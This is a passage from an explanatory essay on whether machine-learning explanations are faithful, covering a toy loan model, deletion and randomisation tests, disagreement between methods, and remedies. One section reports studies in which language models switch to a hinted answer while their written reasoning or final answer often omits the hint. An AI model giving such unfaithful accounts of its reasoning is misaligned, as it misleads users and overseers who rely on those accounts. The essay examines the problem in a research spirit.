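| Her income rises to £45,000 | 1 | refused |
| Her postcode becomes a favoured one | 4 | approved |

Suppose the bank asks a panel to rate two explanations, "your income was too low" and "you live in the wrong area". The panel would probably prefer the first, because low income is a sensible reason to refuse a loan. But the bank would have refused this applicant at any income. If it gives her the explanation the panel preferred, she may spend a year trying to earn more, and she won't learn about the postcode, which she might have wanted to contest.

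Asking people to predict the model's decisions might not expose the error either. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants live in favoured areas and 40 of these have high incomes, while 40 of the other 50 have low incomes. Someone who believes that income decides everything will predict 80 of the 100 decisions correctly. To catch the mistake, the test has to include enough of the other 20 people, for whom income and postcode suggest different decisions.

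### How to measure faithfulness

According to Jacovi and Goldberg, the most common test is to delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, and it has two versions. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output changes without those features, and *sufficiency* measures how well those features alone reproduce it. For example, an approved applicant might score 5. Setting her income to 0 lowers her score to 4, and the bank still approves her, but setting her postcode to 0 lowers it to 1, and the bank refuses her. An explanation that credits her income for the approval fails both versions.

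Removal works well here because the model adds up two separate pieces of evidence. It can mislead when one feature corrects another. Suppose that Londoners' salaries include a £4,000 allowance that all goes on higher rent, and that Londoners are otherwise no better or worse at repaying loans. A good model would subtract £4,000 from the salary of anyone with a London postcode, so that it treats Londoners the same as everyone else. Removing the postcode makes this model less accurate, so the test marks the postcode as important, and a regulator might wrongly conclude that the bank penalises Londoners.

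In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) analyse two-feature models of this kind. They call a feature like the London postcode a *suppressor*, because it doesn't predict the outcome by itself but helps the model remove irrelevant variation from another feature. They report that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all give weight to suppressors. In the London example, a counterfactual explanation could be that an applicant would have scored higher with a different postcode on the form. This would be true, but if she actually moved, she would also lose the allowance, and her score would stay the same.

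A second test checks whether an explanation depends on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the saliency maps before and after. A map that describes what the model has learned should change when the learned weights are replaced. If the weights in the bank's model changed from 1 and 4 to 3 and −2, for example, an explanation that still attributed the decision to income in the same way would be suspect.

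Some methods passed, including maps based on the plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. These maps were sensitive to the new weights. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values while calculating a gradient, produced maps that did not change however much of the model the researchers randomised. With two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers randomised several layers, although the pattern of positive and negative pixels no longer matched the original.

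Adebayo and colleagues also trained models on data with shuffled labels, so the models could memorise the training images but classify new ones no better than chance. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the model had recognised it. An edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced images much like some of the saliency maps. People may find such maps convincing simply because they outline the object.

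The randomisation test can reject a method but can't prove that one is faithful, since a map could change with the weights and still be wrong. Its results also depend on the images used. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. On modified tests like this, Guided Backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did.

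These two-object images also illustrate a third test, in which researchers plant a known cause and check whether the explanation identifies it. If the label depends only on the shape, a map that highlights the digit is wrong. Haufe and colleagues describe a more realistic version, with artificial lesions added to real brain scans. Planting a cause comes closest to giving researchers a right answer to check the explanation against, but only for data that somebody has designed. Researchers must also make sure that the model relies on the planted cause rather than some other clue.

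### When explanation methods disagree

A bank that runs several explanation methods on the same loan refusal may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often run into such disagreements. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another.

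Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. One of their measures, *feature agreement*, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common:

|top *k* of A ∩ top *k* of B| / *k*

If one method lists income, debts and job, and another lists income, postcode and debts, they share two features out of three and score 0.67. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it is in the same position in both lists. Only income is, so the score falls to 0.33.

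For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. Feature agreement looked better for a model of criminal defendants, but the researchers compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.6. For images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (feature agreement of 0.95), but two gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels were almost uncorrelated (0.001).

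Two explanations can disagree without either being false. Suppose a model puts its largest weight on debt and an applicant has no debts. A gradient would rank debt first, because a change in debt would affect her score most. A method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value would give debt zero, because it has contributed nothing to her score. Both results are faithful to the model, but they measure different things, and a loan officer who sees only two conflicting charts has no way to know that.

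To find out how people choose between conflicting explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to another 25 people, about half from industry and half from universities. The most common reasons were that the explanation's method had better theory or was newer (33 per cent), that the explanation matched the participant's intuition (32 per cent), and that LIME or SHAP was the usual choice for tabular data (23 per cent). Only the second reason is based on the explanation itself, and choosing by intuition favours explanations that seem plausible.

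The paper also reports that in 86 per cent of responses, people used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do. These responses came from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no solution, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The group was small, but its members were specialists, and half of them used a rule of thumb to settle a factual question about the model.

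*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models in a way that lets developers control how much explanation methods disagree. This would spare users the conflicting charts, but it wouldn't show that the explanations are right, since methods can agree and still be wrong.

### What language models write about their reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It reads like an explanation, so a user may assume that it describes how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably changed the answer, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

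In a 2025 study by Chen and others, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites these figures and extends the test to 12 models with published weights. Across 498 questions and six kinds of hint, the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Young had one language model judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and used a second procedure that searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models.

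| Model | Single judge | Keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The newer results are much better than those from 2025, but they don't show that models have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39 per cent in the earlier study and 75 per cent in the newer one, but Young's hints were more explicit, the judging may have been more lenient, and the developer may have updated the model. Changing only the judge moved one model's score by 31 percentage points, probably in part because the second procedure required only a single keyword.

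Differences within Young's study are more informative. The single judge found that the models' reasoning acknowledged a hint 79 per cent of the time when it supposedly came from a stolen answer key, but only 36 per cent when the hint was a claim that the model had given the same answer before. Model size was a weak predictor of how often the reasoning acknowledged hints.

Users who read only the final answer may also never learn that a hint changed it. In a rougher count by keyword, about 88 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 29 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but many of the answers may have been too short to include any reasons.

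The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in models' responses to ordinary questions. For instance, a model might answer "yes" when asked if one river is longer than another and "yes" again when asked if it is shorter, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

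Mentioning the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning faithful, so researchers have also examined individual steps. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into the reasoning and measures whether they affect what follows. If the model still reaches the same answer, the altered step probably didn't determine it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, instead let the model finish its response 50 times from each point in the reasoning. The importance of a step *a*, taken after the text *s*, is

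*A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*)

where *V* is the probability of reaching the original answer before the step and *Q* is the probability after it. In one geometry problem, two steps looked almost the same, since in both the model considered whether it had made a mistake. One made no difference. The other, which uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point, raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

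Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that noise in the data allowed. A model trained for the task did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer, but recovered only a small part of the signal in correct ones. The experiment used small models and mostly mathematics, and had no human judges. It still suggests that readable reasoning doesn't show which parts of it mattered.

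### Three responses

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin proposes building models that people can read directly instead of producing separate explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposed rule that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. The rule would rarely allow black boxes, because such a proof is hard to give.

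This would help a lot with the two-feature loan model. A regulator who could read the formula would see the 4 next to "postcode", whatever a panel preferred. But Jacovi and Goldberg caution that "inherently interpretable" is a claim somebody has to test. Researchers treated attention weights, which show how strongly a language model links different words, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on them. Haufe and colleagues add that even a correct reading of a simple formula can mislead. Anyone can see that the London model subtracts £4,000, but they need to know about the allowance to understand why. Simple models also do little to help people who want an explanation of a chatbot.

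Haufe and colleagues would rather define correctness first. They complain that the inventors of LIME never specified which features it should highlight, so whatever the algorithm highlighted counted as important. They want researchers to find out what users and other stakeholders need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and only then design a method and test it on data with known answers. Users would help define the problem but would not judge whether an answer is correct.

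Among other requirements, Haufe and colleagues propose that a method should call a feature important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome the model was trained to predict. Such a method would not highlight the London postcode. That would suit a regulator looking for signs that Londoners are worse borrowers, but it would be wrong for a developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs. Haufe and colleagues accept that different questions require different definitions. They also concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what people meant, so they want stakeholders to help write it.

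A third response is to require both qualities. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably helps a representative of the target group understand something. This definition excludes the false explanation about income, as well as a printout of a million weights, which is correct but doesn't help.

Requiring proof of faithfulness would exclude nearly every post-hoc explanation of a large model. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that an explanation simpler than the model must lose some information, so the two will always differ in some cases. They recommend instead measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or group of inputs. A bank could then use LIME for the kinds of application where it had passed the tests, and another method for the rest.

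### When leaving things out misleads

Defenders of human-centred XAI can reply that giving a listener only a few of the true causes isn't lying, and that a complete account may be useless. Mathur and Desai imagine Margaret, a 72-year-old whose health app advises her to raise something with her doctor. When she asks why, it gives her accurate figures for her fatigue, blood pressure and use of medication. She is still confused after reading them twice, and says nothing at her next appointment. The scenario is invented, but a faithful explanation still fails if nobody understands it.

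The reply works when someone first establishes what the model did and then shortens the account. In 2017, Herman suggested producing the most faithful explanation possible, then adapting it to the user as a separate step. Researchers can test the first step without participants and the second with them. For Margaret, the app could say that her blood pressure has been high for two weeks and offer the other figures if she wants them.

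Shortening can still introduce errors. Herman's example is a decision tree 40 levels deep, cut to 10 so that people can follow it. The smaller tree may give some applicants a different answer from the full one, in which case it no longer describes the same decision. The bank can check this by running both trees on past applications and counting how often they agree.

A selective explanation, like a list of LIME's top three features, can mislead even when it is true. In the two-feature model, a high income adds a point, so "your low income reduced your score" is accurate. But the applicant will reasonably assume that this is the main reason and that earning more would help. The bank could detect the problem by raising her income in the model and seeing that the model still refuses her. More generally, it could work out what someone would do or expect after reading the explanation, and check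 whether the model behaves as that person would expect. This check would not be enough if she wanted to challenge the decision, because the bank might leave out a minor feature that was unlawful to use.

Such checks depend on a correct guess about how people will read the explanation, which tests on models cannot provide. Suppose the bank truthfully tells the applicant that postcode has a weight of 4 and income a weight of 1. She might wrongly conclude that a large enough salary would make up for her address. Researchers could discover this misunderstanding by asking her what she would need to earn, but not by removing features or randomising the model's weights.
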